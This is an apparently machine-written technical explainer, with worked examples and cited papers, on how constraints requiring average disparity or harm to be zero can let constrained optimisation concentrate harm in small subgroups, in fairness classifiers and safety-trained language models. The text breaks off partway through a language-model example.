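# Average-zero disparity constraints and the concentration of harm in small subgroups of safety-trained models

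## Averages, disparities and Lagrange multipliers

An average-zero disparity constraint is a training rule that requires some measure of unequal treatment or harm to average zero over everyone a machine-learning system deals with. It sets no condition on any particular person or group. Engineers use this rule and similar ones to make language models safer and to make classifiers fairer, such as programs that sort loan applicants by risk. A system can satisfy the rule while treating a few small groups much worse than the rest, provided that it treats other people well enough to bring the average back to zero. Whether training tends to produce that outcome is a question in constrained optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best choice among those meeting a given condition.

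For example, a courier firm might run two daily routes, A and B, which carry the same number of parcels. The firm promises every customer a delivery time, but saves on drivers and fuel when its vans run late. Running *a* minutes late on route A saves 6a − a²/2 pounds a day, and running *b* minutes late on route B saves 2b − b²/2 pounds. A negative value means the van is early, which costs money. The firm wants to make the total saving, called the *objective*, as large as possible. Without any constraint, it would run 6 minutes late on A and 2 minutes late on B, and save £20 a day.

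Now suppose that the firm's contract requires deliveries to be on time on average. This is a *constraint*, a condition that the schedule must meet even if that worsens the objective. Since the routes carry equal numbers of parcels, the constraint is a + b = 0. The best schedule that meets it, called the *constrained optimum*, is 2 minutes late on A and 2 minutes early on B. This saves £10 on route A and costs £6 on route B, for a net saving of £4.

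### The disparity and its average

A *disparity* is a signed number d that measures how much worse (positive) or better (negative) a person or group fares than some stated reference. The courier's minutes late are a disparity whose reference is the promised time. In a fairness problem, the reference may be the treatment the same person would get if their sex or race were different. The average-zero constraint is E[d] = 0, where E is the average over the whole population. The reference must be set independently of the population's average. If d measured each person's treatment against that average, E[d] would equal zero whatever the system did, and the constraint would have no effect.

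*Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues, 2024) studies a constraint of this form. Its predictor ψ(x, w) takes a sensitive attribute x, coded 0 or 1, and everything else known about the person, w. The constraint requires the difference between the two groups' predictions at the same w, ψ(1, w) − ψ(0, w), to average to zero over the population. When a high prediction is worse for the person, as with a predicted risk of default, this difference is the disparity against group 1.

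An upper limit on average harm, E[h] ≤ c, is a looser requirement than an equality, because a system already under the limit needs no change. A system whose average treatment is better than the reference still violates an equality. For upper limits, the procedure of Nabi and colleagues first checks the unconstrained predictor and keeps it if it satisfies the limit. In their simulations, the unconstrained predictor passed once they had loosened the bound past the effect already present in the data, which was about 1.27 in size.

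Many fairness rules instead require equal averages across named groups. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) gives the example of demographic parity, which requires the share of favourable decisions in each protected group to equal the share in the whole population. Each group has its own constraint, which does not control how outcomes are distributed within the group. Suppose the courier's contract required equal average lateness for businesses and households. If both routes serve businesses and households in the same proportions, the schedule with A late and B early meets this requirement. It would fail only if the contract also required equal average lateness for the two routes.

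A limit on every individual, such as d ≤ 1 for each parcel, rules out that schedule, and no one has to name a group. A constraint on an average can do the same if it averages squares. Squares are never negative, so E[d²] = 0 only when d is zero for almost everyone. Barthakur and Chamon use this type of constraint to make neural networks obey a physical equation throughout a region, where errors in different places must not offset each other.

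### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to fold the constraint into the objective. The result is the *Lagrangian*, in the words of Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, a "weighted sum of objective and constraint functions". For the courier it is the total saving minus λ times the average lateness:

L = (6a − a²/2) + (2b − b²/2) − λ(a + b)/2

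The weight λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Once λ is fixed, the firm no longer faces a constraint. It pays λ pounds for each minute of average lateness and picks the most profitable schedule at that price, which is a = 6 − λ/2 and b = 2 − λ/2. The average lateness is zero only when λ = 8, and the schedule at that price is the constrained optimum, 2 minutes late on A and 2 minutes early on B.

The price also measures what the constraint costs. If the contract allowed an average lateness of a tenth of a minute, the best saving would rise from £4 to £4.79, an increase close to 8 × 0.1 = £0.80. In general, as Barthakur and Chamon explain, the multiplier equals the rate at which the best attainable value changes as the constraint's target changes. This holds exactly for well-behaved problems and approximately for large neural networks.

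Lagrange multipliers can show where a requirement is hard to meet, if there are enough of them. Barthakur and Chamon trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with a separate constraint for each category requiring the model to fit that category's training pictures perfectly. The final multipliers had a correlation of 0.89 with the error rates on new pictures. A constraint on one population-wide average has only one multiplier, so it provides no such breakdown.

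The right multiplier isn't known in advance, so training searches for it. Tibshirani's lecture slides, *Dual Ascent*, describe the multiplier as the price of a resource, which rises when users take too much, falls when there is slack, and never goes below zero. The floor at zero applies to upper limits. For an equality such as E[d] = 0, the multiplier can take either sign. For example, a firm that tended to run early would need a subsidy for lateness, which is a negative price, to bring its average back up to zero.

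Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, write out the loop for machine learning. It starts from a price of zero and repeats two steps:

1. Train the model to do as well as possible on the objective plus the constraint term at the current price.
2. Measure how far the model breaks the constraint, multiply by a step size, and add the result to the price.

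In practice a single small adjustment of the model often stands in for the full training of step 1. For the courier, with a step size of 1, the loop runs like this:

| Round | Price λ | Route A, minutes late | Route B, minutes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Each round moves the price half the remaining distance to 8. With a step size of 4, the price would jump between 0 and 16 forever, and the firm would average 4 minutes late one day and 4 minutes early the next.

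Real training can oscillate in the same way, and a smaller step does not always prevent it, because several models may be equally good for a given multiplier value and some of them violate the constraint. In one fairness task, Elenter and colleagues found that after the model's accuracy had settled, it still violated at least one constraint in 85% of iterations. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model comes close to satisfying its constraints once the multipliers reach their optimal values. Noisy measurements can cause instability too. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) describes a fairness experiment in which the multipliers became unstable under an update rule that amplified the noise, even though the experimenters updated them only once per pass through the data and measured the violation on the entire training set.

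The last column of the table is the important one for small groups. The multiplier changes only in response to the average. If route A had been 50 minutes late in the first round and route B 42 minutes early, the average would still have been 4, and the multiplier would have risen by the same amount.

### Policies, reward models and the KL penalty

Language-model training fits the same framework with a few extra terms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, known as RLHF. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The *reward model* is a second model that learns from people's choices between responses and then scores new ones. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus a *KL penalty*. This penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler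 divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model and leaves it less room to pursue reward. β acts as a multiplier, and according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models adjusted it in a loop, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when below. Later practice mostly settled on a small fixed β, and some 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. Safety training can add a constraint on harm to this objective, as Safe RLHF does by setting an upper limit on average harm.

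### Permission and incentive

Whether average-zero constraints concentrate harm depends on two questions. The first is whether the constraint permits any solution that severely harms a small group. Arithmetic is enough to answer this, without considering the objective. The second is whether one of these harmful solutions scores highest on the objective among all the solutions that satisfy the constraint.

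The courier's contract allows perfect punctuality, but it also allows the courier to be 100 minutes late on A and 100 minutes early on B. The constrained optimum is 2 minutes late on A and 2 minutes early on B because lateness initially saves £6 a minute on A but only £2 a minute on B. If both routes had route A's savings curve, the optimum would be punctuality on both, even though the contract would still allow the same schedules.

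Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, work through a prediction problem in which the incentive is harder to see. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1 and has a background feature x, spread evenly between −2 and 2. At x = 2 about 88% of people belong to group 1, and at x = −2 about 12% do. People benefit from high predictions, and the most accurate predictor gives members of group 1 a prediction 0.75 higher than members of group 0 at every value of x. The objective is to minimize the squared error of the predictions, under the constraint that this gap must average to zero.

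Giving both groups the same prediction at each x would satisfy the constraint, but it is not the optimum. Nabi and Benkeser's formula changes predictions most where one of the groups is scarce. Changing the predictions of a few people reduces accuracy only slightly, but it counts in full towards the constraint, which compares the two groups at each x regardless of how many members of each are there. At x = 2, where group 1 is the large majority, its members' predictions fall by 0.15. At x = −2, where group 1 is the small minority, they fall by 1.12. The original gap of 0.75 in favour of group 1 becomes a gap of 0.52 against it at x = −2, while around x = 0 group 1 is still ahead by 0.22.

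The constrained optimum is only slightly more accurate than the best predictor that treats the two groups alike at every x. The optimum adds 0.100 to the mean squared error of the unconstrained predictor, while the equal-treatment predictor would add 0.107. Under equal treatment, the same member of group 1 at x = −2 would lose 0.66 instead of 1.12.

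## What an average of zero permits

The courier's two routes carried equal numbers of parcels, so an average lateness of zero required route B to run as early as route A ran late. Suppose instead that route A carries only 2% of the parcels. Its deliveries can then be 49 minutes late while all the others are one minute early, and the average lateness is still zero. Most customers would hardly notice the difference, but those on route A would wait most of an hour longer.

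### The arithmetic of cancellation

Let a subgroup make up a share p of the population and have an average disparity of h. If the average over everyone is zero, the average disparity r of everyone else must satisfy

ph + (1 − p)r = 0, which gives r = −hp/(1 − p)

*Cancellation* occurs when better-than-required treatment in one place offsets harm in another. With p = 2% and h = 0.49, r is −0.01. For example, a bank with a target of wrongly rejecting 5% of creditworthy applicants would meet it exactly by rejecting 54% of those in a 2% subgroup and 4% of the rest.

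The same relation holds around averages other than zero. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019), a paper on estimating averages from corrupted data, uses the general form, in which the distance of a subgroup from the population average is (1 − p)/p times everyone else's distance, where p is the subgroup's share of the population. That multiplier is 1 for half the population, 49 for a 2% subgroup and 999 for 0.1%.

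A subgroup's harm can cancel out in the average only if other people can be treated better than the reference. If no one's disparity can fall below −m, the average disparity of a subgroup with population share p cannot exceed m(1 − p)/p. When the reference is already the best possible treatment, m is zero, so an average of zero means that almost no one has any disparity. An upper limit on average harm can allow harm to be concentrated in a subgroup without any cancellation. If harm cannot go below zero and its average may be as high as 0.01, a 2% subgroup can suffer an average harm of 0.5, as long as no one else is harmed.

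Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel in a summary measure of unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, study risk scores, such as a lender's predictions of default. One of their measures is a weighted sum of the gaps between two groups' actual default rates at each score. The gaps keep their signs, so the total can be zero when group 1 defaults more often than group 0 at low scores and less often at high scores. The weights are larger for common scores and for scores where the two groups are similar in size. A score at which one group makes up 2% of the people has about a thirteenth of the weight of an equally common score with an even split. Elzayn and Goldin describe the cancellation as a mathematical fact and do not defend it ethically. They note that a regulator who objects to it could target the largest gap or add up the absolute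 gaps.

### Limiting the spread

An engineer could also limit how widely disparities vary. The usual measure of spread is the *standard deviation* σ, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. When the mean is zero, σ² equals E[d²].

The limit on σ translates into a limit on any subgroup's average. Differences between people within the subgroup, or within the rest of the population, can only add to the spread. The spread is therefore smallest when everyone in the subgroup has disparity h and everyone else has disparity r, which means that

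σ² ≥ ph² + (1 − p)r² = h²p/(1 − p)

and so

h ≤ σ√((1 − p)/p)

For a 2% subgroup the square root is 7, so a standard deviation of 0.1 allows that subgroup an average disparity of up to 0.7. *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (Cai, Mao and Song, 2026) gives the same formula for investment losses. If an investor knows only the mean and standard deviation, the average loss in the worst 2% of cases could be as much as seven standard deviations above the mean.

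The bound can't be tightened without more information, because some populations reach it. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the two-valued distribution that does so. In the 2% example, the subgroup's members all have a disparity of 0.7 and everyone else has a disparity of about −0.014. Most distributions are much less extreme. If disparities followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the worst-off 2% would average about 0.24.

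The table gives the largest average disparity that a subgroup can have in two situations. In the middle column, everyone else averages 0.01 better than the reference. In the right-hand column, the only limit is a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Subgroup's share | Everyone else averages −0.01 | Standard deviation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
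| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 3.16 |

Both limits weaken as the subgroup shrinks, because a smaller subgroup has less weight in the average. A subgroup with population share p and harm h adds ph to the average disparity, so one that is a hundred times smaller can have about a hundred times the harm for the same contribution. It adds ph² to the average square, so under that limit the harm can grow only about tenfold. For a single person in a population of a million, the limit on the average square still permits a harm of about 1,000 standard deviations.

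Many disparities have a maximum. A difference between two probabilities, for instance, cannot exceed 1. With σ = 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 for subgroups smaller than about 1% of the population, so it rules out nothing for them. To guarantee that no 2% subgroup averages worse than 0.1, the engineer would have to keep σ at or below about 0.014, or about 0.003 for 0.1% subgroups.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, tried limiting the spread in practice. Without needing to know who belongs to which group, their method reduces the variation in a model's *losses*, which score how wrong each prediction is, while trying not to raise the average loss. They prove that the gap in average loss between the best-served and worst-served groups is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the losses, however one divides the data.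 But the constant in their proof grows roughly with the square of the number of training examples, and they acknowledge that the bound is loose. The smallest constant that works for every division of N examples is √(2N), which is still about 45 for a thousand examples.

On a dataset of law students, the method cut the variance of the losses by 83% compared with ordinary training, but accuracy for the worst-served group rose only from 74.5% to 75.3%, which could easily be noise. Accuracy may have changed so little partly because it records only whether each yes-or-no prediction was right. Wang and colleagues found larger improvements in fairness on tasks where the model predicts a number.

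### Naming groups

Rules that compare named groups, such as men and women, allow high scores for some members of a group to offset poor scores for others, as Buyl and De Bie (2022) explain in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this problem *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

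Their toy example appears in a more colourful version in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). People are either blue or green and either male or female, and the four combinations are equally common. A classifier accepts all blue men and all green women, and rejects everyone else. Its acceptance rates are as follows:

| | Blue | Green | Both colours |
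|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier passes tests by sex and by colour because it accepts half of the people in each of these groups. But it accepts all blue men and green women, and rejects all green men and blue women. Relative to the overall acceptance rate of 50%, the rejected groups have a disparity of 0.5 and the accepted groups have a disparity of −0.5. These cancel within each sex and within each colour.

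Testing pairs of attributes would catch this classifier, but it would miss a similar one that depends on three attributes. Suppose that half of the people in each combination of color and sex are under 40, and that a new classifier accepts people who have an even number of the traits "blue", "male" and "under 40". It accepts half of the people in every pair, such as blue men or women under 40, but either everyone or no one in each combination of all three attributes.

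Equal acceptance rates at every intersection of attributes guarantee equal rates for each attribute separately, because a large group's average is a weighted average of its parts, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves a similar result for a broad class of fairness measures and confirms that fairness for each attribute does not guarantee fairness at the intersections.

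Testing every intersection is difficult because their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, each containing less than 0.1% of the population on average. Buyl and De Bie warn that groups this small lose the statistical power that made group averages useful. Testing every conceivable subgroup is impossible because, as Kearns and colleagues observe, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies.

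*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* defines fairness over a large but structured collection of subgroups. For each one, it multiplies the gap between the subgroup's acceptance rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population, and requires the product to be at most a tolerance γ. With γ = 0.01, the acceptance rate of a 2% subgroup can differ from the overall rate by up to 50 percentage points, and that of a 1% subgroup by any amount. Kearns and colleagues accept this because a limited sample cannot give reliable rates for very small groups.

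Gerrymandering also occurs outside toy examples. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) cites DeGraffenreid v General Motors, in which five Black women sued the company over its seniority system. The evidence did not show discrimination against women in general, and the court refused to let the plaintiffs sue specifically on behalf of Black women.

The relevant subgroup may be defined by one protected attribute and an unprotected trait, such as interest in a product. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes an advertiser who shows a product to people likely to want it in one group and to people very unlikely to want it in another. The advertiser can reach equal shares of both groups while people in the second group who would have wanted the product never hear of it. A test that uses only protected attributes would not find them.

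### Simpson's paradox and errors on rare groups

Simpson's paradox also involves averages that hide differences between subgroups, but there, combining the subgroups' data reverses a comparison between two groups. Buyl and De Bie use the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Across the six largest departments, 45% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants got in, yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six. More women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. If both sexes had applied to the departments in the same proportions as applicants overall, and each department's admission rates had stayed the same, about 39% of men and 43% of women would have got in.

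The Berkeley reversal depends on men and women having applied to different mixes of departments. An average-zero constraint averages one signed number over one population, so it cannot produce such a reversal. If the disparity were positive in every subgroup, the overall average would be positive too. Cancellation requires disparities of opposite signs, and it can happen even when the mixes are identical, as in the example of blue men and green women, where half of each colour is male.

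A model may also do badly on a small group because it has seen few examples of it. This can happen without any constraint and without an offsetting benefit to other groups. In the law-student data of Wang and colleagues, training without any fairness requirement gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 74.5% for the worst-served group. Buyl and De Bie also cite evidence that darker-skinned women often face the highest error rates in classification.

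More data from the affected group will often reduce errors caused by a shortage of examples, but it would not remove cancellation. The Nabi and Benkeser predictor that left group 1 behind by 0.52 at x = −2 was optimal for a fully known population, with no sampling error. To check whether the constraint causes cancellation, an engineer could train the same model with and without it. If it does, the constrained model would show a higher disparity for the small group and lower disparities elsewhere. The two problems can occur together, since a model can leave a rare group's errors uncorrected and meet the constraint by treating everyone else slightly better.

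### From permission to prediction

A constraint that allows a 2% subgroup to be worse off by 0.49 also allows it to be better off by 0.49 if everyone else is worse off by 0.01. Nothing in the constraint makes one outcome more likely than the other.

The gerrymandering example has the same limitation. Kearns and colleagues assume that the correct answers are evenly split and unrelated to colour or sex. A classifier that accepts only blue men and green women is therefore right half the time, and so is one that decides by coin toss. Optimising for accuracy alone would not favour either classifier.

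## Where the constrained optimum puts the harm

An average-zero constraint allows a small group to do either badly or well. The objective determines which through each group's *exchange rate*, which is how much the objective gains in that group per extra unit of disparity there. For the courier's first moments of lateness, this rate was £6 a minute on route A and £2 a minute on route B.

The size of the resulting disparities depends on the form of the objective. The gain may be linear in the disparity, come from a squared error, or be a language model's reward minus a KL penalty, and each case has an exact solution. The examples below are original calculations with invented numbers, except those credited to a paper.

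### Linear objectives

Suppose that a group with population share p and exchange rate a can have any disparity d from −1, the best treatment available, to 1, the worst. In a linear problem every unit of disparity in the group is worth the same, so the objective is the sum of p × a × d over all groups. The constraint is that the sum of p × d equals zero. Subtracting λ times that sum from the objective gives the Lagrangian

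L = Σ p(a − λ)d

Each group has its own term, so an optimiser can choose each d separately. If a is greater than λ, the term grows as d rises, so the best choice is d = 1. If a is less than λ, the best choice is d = −1. If a equals λ, the term is zero for any d, and the d of this *marginal group* is whatever value brings the average disparity to zero.

Suppose three groups make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the population and have exchange rates of 1, 2 and 5. If λ were between 1 and 2, the 90% group would have a disparity of −1 and the average would be −0.8. If λ were below 1, every group would have a disparity of +1. Only λ = 1 allows an average of zero. The two small groups then have a disparity of +1, which adds 0.10 to the average, and the 90% group offsets this with a disparity of about −0.11. The objective is 0.16, compared with zero if no group had any disparity.

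Giving the same three groups different exchange rates changes who suffers:

| Exchange rates (90%, 8%, 2% group) | λ | Disparity of 90% group | Disparity of 8% group | Disparity of 2% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | 1 | −0.11 | +1 | +1 |
| 5, 2, 1 | 5 | +0.11 | −1 | −1 |
| 2, 1, 5 | 2 | +0.07 | −1 | +1 |

In every row, the 90% group's exchange rate is the threshold for the other groups. Its own disparity stays within 0.11 of zero, because the other groups make up only 10% of the population and could not offset anything larger. The linear objective pushes each small group to an extreme, which is +1 (harm) if the group's exchange rate is higher than the majority's and −1 if it is lower.

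A group's small size does not itself cause the harm, because the group's share of the population multiplies both its gain and its contribution to the average, and so cancels out of the comparison between a and λ. If the population consisted of ten equal groups with ten different exchange rates, five would go to +1 and five to −1.

Even without a majority group, harm can fall on a small share of people if treatment can get much worse than the reference but only slightly better. Suppose that d can range from −0.02 to 1 and that everyone has a different exchange rate. The optimum then gives d = 1 to the 2% of people with the highest exchange rates, even if nobody had defined them as a group beforehand, and d = −0.02 to everyone else.

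At λ = 1 in the first row, the 90% group's term is zero for every d, so λ alone does not determine that group's disparity. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, warn that the usual search for the right λ is not necessarily correct for linear objectives. An optimiser that responded only to λ could swing the 90% group's disparity between −1 and +1 without settling on −0.11.

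### Approval thresholds

The all-or-nothing rule comes from an old result in statistics, the generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma. Statisticians originally used the lemma to design the test most likely to detect a real effect at a given rate of false alarms. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) apply it to yes-or-no decisions, because a classifier's error rate and several common measures of unfairness are linear in its decisions.

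For example, a bank that wants as few mistakes as possible approves applicants whose probability of repaying is above 50%. If it must also approve equal shares of two groups, Zeng and colleagues show that the most accurate rule moves each group's threshold:

- group 1 needs a probability above 1/2 + t/(2p₁)
- group 0 needs a probability above 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the groups' population shares, and t is a single number that serves as the multiplier. Each group's threshold shifts in inverse proportion to its share, so if group 1 makes up 2% of applicants, its threshold moves 49 times as far as group 0's.

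Group size cancelled out in the three-group example, but it matters under this constraint, which compares the averages of two groups. Among 10,000 applicants, one extra rejection lowers the approval rate of a 200-member group by half a percentage point, but that of the other 9,800 by only about a hundredth of a point. A decision in the small group does far more to close the gap, so it is worth making a worse mistake there. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022), an earlier version of the work, also explains the dependence on size by the need to preserve accuracy.

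Suppose that repayment probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1 in the 98% group and from 0.2 to 1 in the 2% group. Without the constraint, the bank approves 50% of the large group and 62.5% of the small one. To satisfy the constraint optimally, the bank lowers the large group's threshold to 49.8%, raises the small group's to 59.8%, and approves 50.2% of each. About one in eight members of the small group lose their loan, while about one in 500 members of the large group gain one. The absolute numbers are similar, since out of 100,000 applicants, about 250 lose a loan and about 200 gain one.

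The small group loses in this example because, without the constraint, it had the higher approval rate. If its repayment probabilities ranged from 0 to 0.8, the bank would approve only 37.5% of the group without the constraint. With the constraint, the group's threshold would fall to 40.2%, and about one in eight of its members would gain a loan.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes how to reach such a rule by reversing decisions, beginning with those that reduce accuracy least. Starting from the most accurate classifier, the decision-maker accepts the strongest rejected candidates in the disadvantaged group and rejects the weakest accepted candidates in the other group. Nobody in the disadvantaged group has to lose an acceptance, and the decision-maker can make this a formal requirement while still using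 a threshold rule.

That protection can fail when the classifier has no access to group membership when it makes decisions. Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring data for 2,000 people in which past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. They then trained a classifier to hire men and women at similar rates, using sex during training but not as an input afterwards. The classifier came close to equal rates by using hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but correlated with sex. As a result, it accepted some long-haired men. Women as a group did better, but some short-haired women, a subgroup nobody had named, were rejected when a classifier based on experience would have hired them.

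### Squared error

For models that predict a number and are trained to minimise the average squared error, Nabi and colleagues derive an exact solution under their average-zero constraint on the gap between two groups' predictions. A *stratum* is all the people with the same background features w. The share of the stratum that belongs to group x, where x is 0 or 1, is π(x|w), and the change in that group's prediction from its unconstrained value is δ(x, w).

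If the unconstrained predictions were the best possible, these changes add the following to the squared error in the stratum:

π(1|w)δ(1, w)² + π(0|w)δ(0, w)²

They also change the gap by δ(1, w) − δ(0, w). At the optimum, the cost of moving either prediction a little further must equal the price of the gap it removes. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives 2π(x|w)δ(x, w) + λ(2x − 1) = 0, and therefore

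δ(x, w) = −λ(2x − 1)/(2π(x|w))

The factor 2x − 1 is 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0, so the groups' predictions move in opposite directions. The share π is in the denominator, so the rarer group moves further. The stratum's own share of the population has dropped out, because it multiplies both the error and the gap. Nabi and colleagues also give a formula for the multiplier:

λ = 2 × (average initial gap) / (average of 1/π(1|w) + 1/π(0|w))

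In an example with two equally common strata, A and B, group 1's prediction is initially 0.2 higher than group 0's in both. Group 1 makes up 50% of stratum A and 2% of stratum B. The sum 1/π(1|w) + 1/π(0|w) is 4 in A and about 51 in B, for an average of about 27.5. The multiplier is therefore 0.4/27.5, or about 0.0145.

| Stratum | Group 1's share | Initial gap | Change for group 1 | Change for group 0 | Final gap |
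|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | +0.2 | −0.015 | +0.015 | +0.171 |
| B | 2% | +0.2 | −0.364 | +0.007 | −0.171 |

The average gap is zero, but treatment is still unequal in both strata. Most of the original gap remains in A. In B the gap has reversed, because the prediction for the 2% group has fallen by 0.36, which is 25 times the fall for the 50% group.

Distorting the rare group's predictions again adds the least to average error. Lowering group 1's prediction by 0.1 narrows the gap by 0.1 in either stratum. This affects half the people in A and adds 0.005 to that stratum's average squared error, while in B it affects one person in fifty and adds 0.0002.

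Closing the gap in both strata would add at least 0.0054 to the mean squared error, while the optimum adds only 0.0015. Treating the strata differently has a greater benefit here than in the earlier example from Nabi and Benkeser, because the two groups are evenly balanced in one stratum and very unbalanced in the other.

When every stratum starts with the same gap, the formula implies that the gap reverses wherever 1/π(1|w) + 1/π(0|w), which measures how unevenly the two groups are balanced, is above average. If the mix of groups is the same everywhere, the optimum closes every gap exactly. It would also close both gaps in the example if the constraint gave each stratum a weight of π(1|w) × π(0|w), because a gap would then count for less where one group was scarce. The distortion therefore arises because the loss and the constraint weight people differently.

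The distortion is larger if the unbalanced stratum is uncommon. If B contained 10% of the population instead of half, the 2% group's prediction would fall by 1.15. That group would be 0.2% of the population, and its final gap would be −0.97. The gap in A, which contains the other 90%, would be +0.11.

A fall of 1.15 is impossible if the prediction is a probability. Nabi and colleagues therefore also solve the problem for *cross-entropy*, a loss for probabilities that becomes very large when a model assigns almost no chance to something that happens. The new prediction ψ then relates to the original prediction ψ₀ by

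ψ₀ − ψ = λ(2x − 1)ψ(1 − ψ)/π(x|w)

The share is still in the denominator, but the factor ψ(1 − ψ) shrinks towards zero as the prediction ψ nears 0 or 1, so ψ always stays between those limits. Suppose the original predictions are 60% for group 1 and 40% for group 0. If the two strata are equally common, group 1's prediction falls to 58% in A and 25% in B. If B contains only 10% of the population, it falls to 52% in A and 7% in B. A, the evenly balanced stratum, has to contribute more when B is small because the predictions in B cannot fall far enough.

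Wei and colleagues obtain the same kind of solution for a constraint that compares the average scores of named groups, again with the group's share of the population in the denominator of the adjustment. If the model can use membership in a group directly, the adjustment required for equal average scores preserves the ranking of that group's members.

An unusual combination of features can have the same effect as belonging to a rare group. In another example from Nabi and Benkeser, the two groups are equally common at every value of the background feature x. Each person either has or lacks a trait, such as a qualification, that is more common in group 1. The constraint covers only the direct influence of group membership, so it averages the gap over the trait as it occurs in group 0. Members of group 1 without the trait then count for more, because lacking it is rarer in group 1 than in group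 0. Their predictions move about 4.5 times as far as those of members with the trait. At x = 2, members without the trait make up only about 0.4% of group 1.

Nabi and colleagues present their formula as a method for building fair predictors and do not conclude that it concentrates harm in rare groups. Nabi and Benkeser notice, though, that the largest adjustments fall on less common cases. They describe this as a targeted correction of unfairness that makes large changes where those changes affect the constraint most.

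Whether the change is a harm depends on what the prediction is used for. If universities use it to award places, the 2% group in stratum B loses a great deal from the fall of 0.36. If a bank uses it as a predicted risk of default, the same fall benefits that group, while the members of group 1 in stratum A are still at a disadvantage. The direction of the change also depends on which group is rare. If group 0 made up 2% of stratum B, its prediction would rise by 0.36. Under squared error, predictions for rare groups therefore change by a large amount, but this harms a group only when its prediction moves in the direction that is worse for it.

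### Language models with a KL penalty

Safety training can add an average-cost limit to a language model's KL-penalised objective. For a prompt x and reply y, the cost c(x, y) measures how harmful the reply is, and r(x, y) is its reward. The policy is π.

Once λ is fixed, the Lagrangian splits into a separate problem for each prompt. The policy chooses a probability π(y) for each reply so as to maximise

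Σ π(y)[r(y) − λc(y)] − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where π_ref is the starting model. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one reply to another must make no difference. This means that r(y) − λc(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every reply. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The best policy therefore raises the starting model's probabilities for replies with high reward and lowers them for replies with high cost. A reply's advantage is its reward minus λ times its cost, and λ is the same for every prompt.

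Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove this result in full in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. When the limit on cost is binding, λ is the value at which the average cost over all prompts equals the limit. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the same formula and uses it to decide which of two replies a model should learn to prefer.

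The formula also holds for several constraints at once. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires a model to be safer than its starting version by a chosen margin on each of several measures. Each measure has its own multiplier, but each margin still applies to an average over all prompts. With a margin of zero, each constraint caps the average disparity at zero, measured against the starting model's behaviour on the same prompts.

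Suppose each prompt has two possible replies, a safe one with a cost of −1 and an unsafe one with a cost of +1. The starting model gives them equal probability, and β is 1. The reward for the unsafe reply is higher by 1 on 98% of prompts (the ordinary prompts) and by 4 on the other 2% (the high-gain prompts). The odds of an unsafe reply are then exp(1 − 2λ) on ordinary prompts and exp(4 − 2λ) on high-gain prompts.

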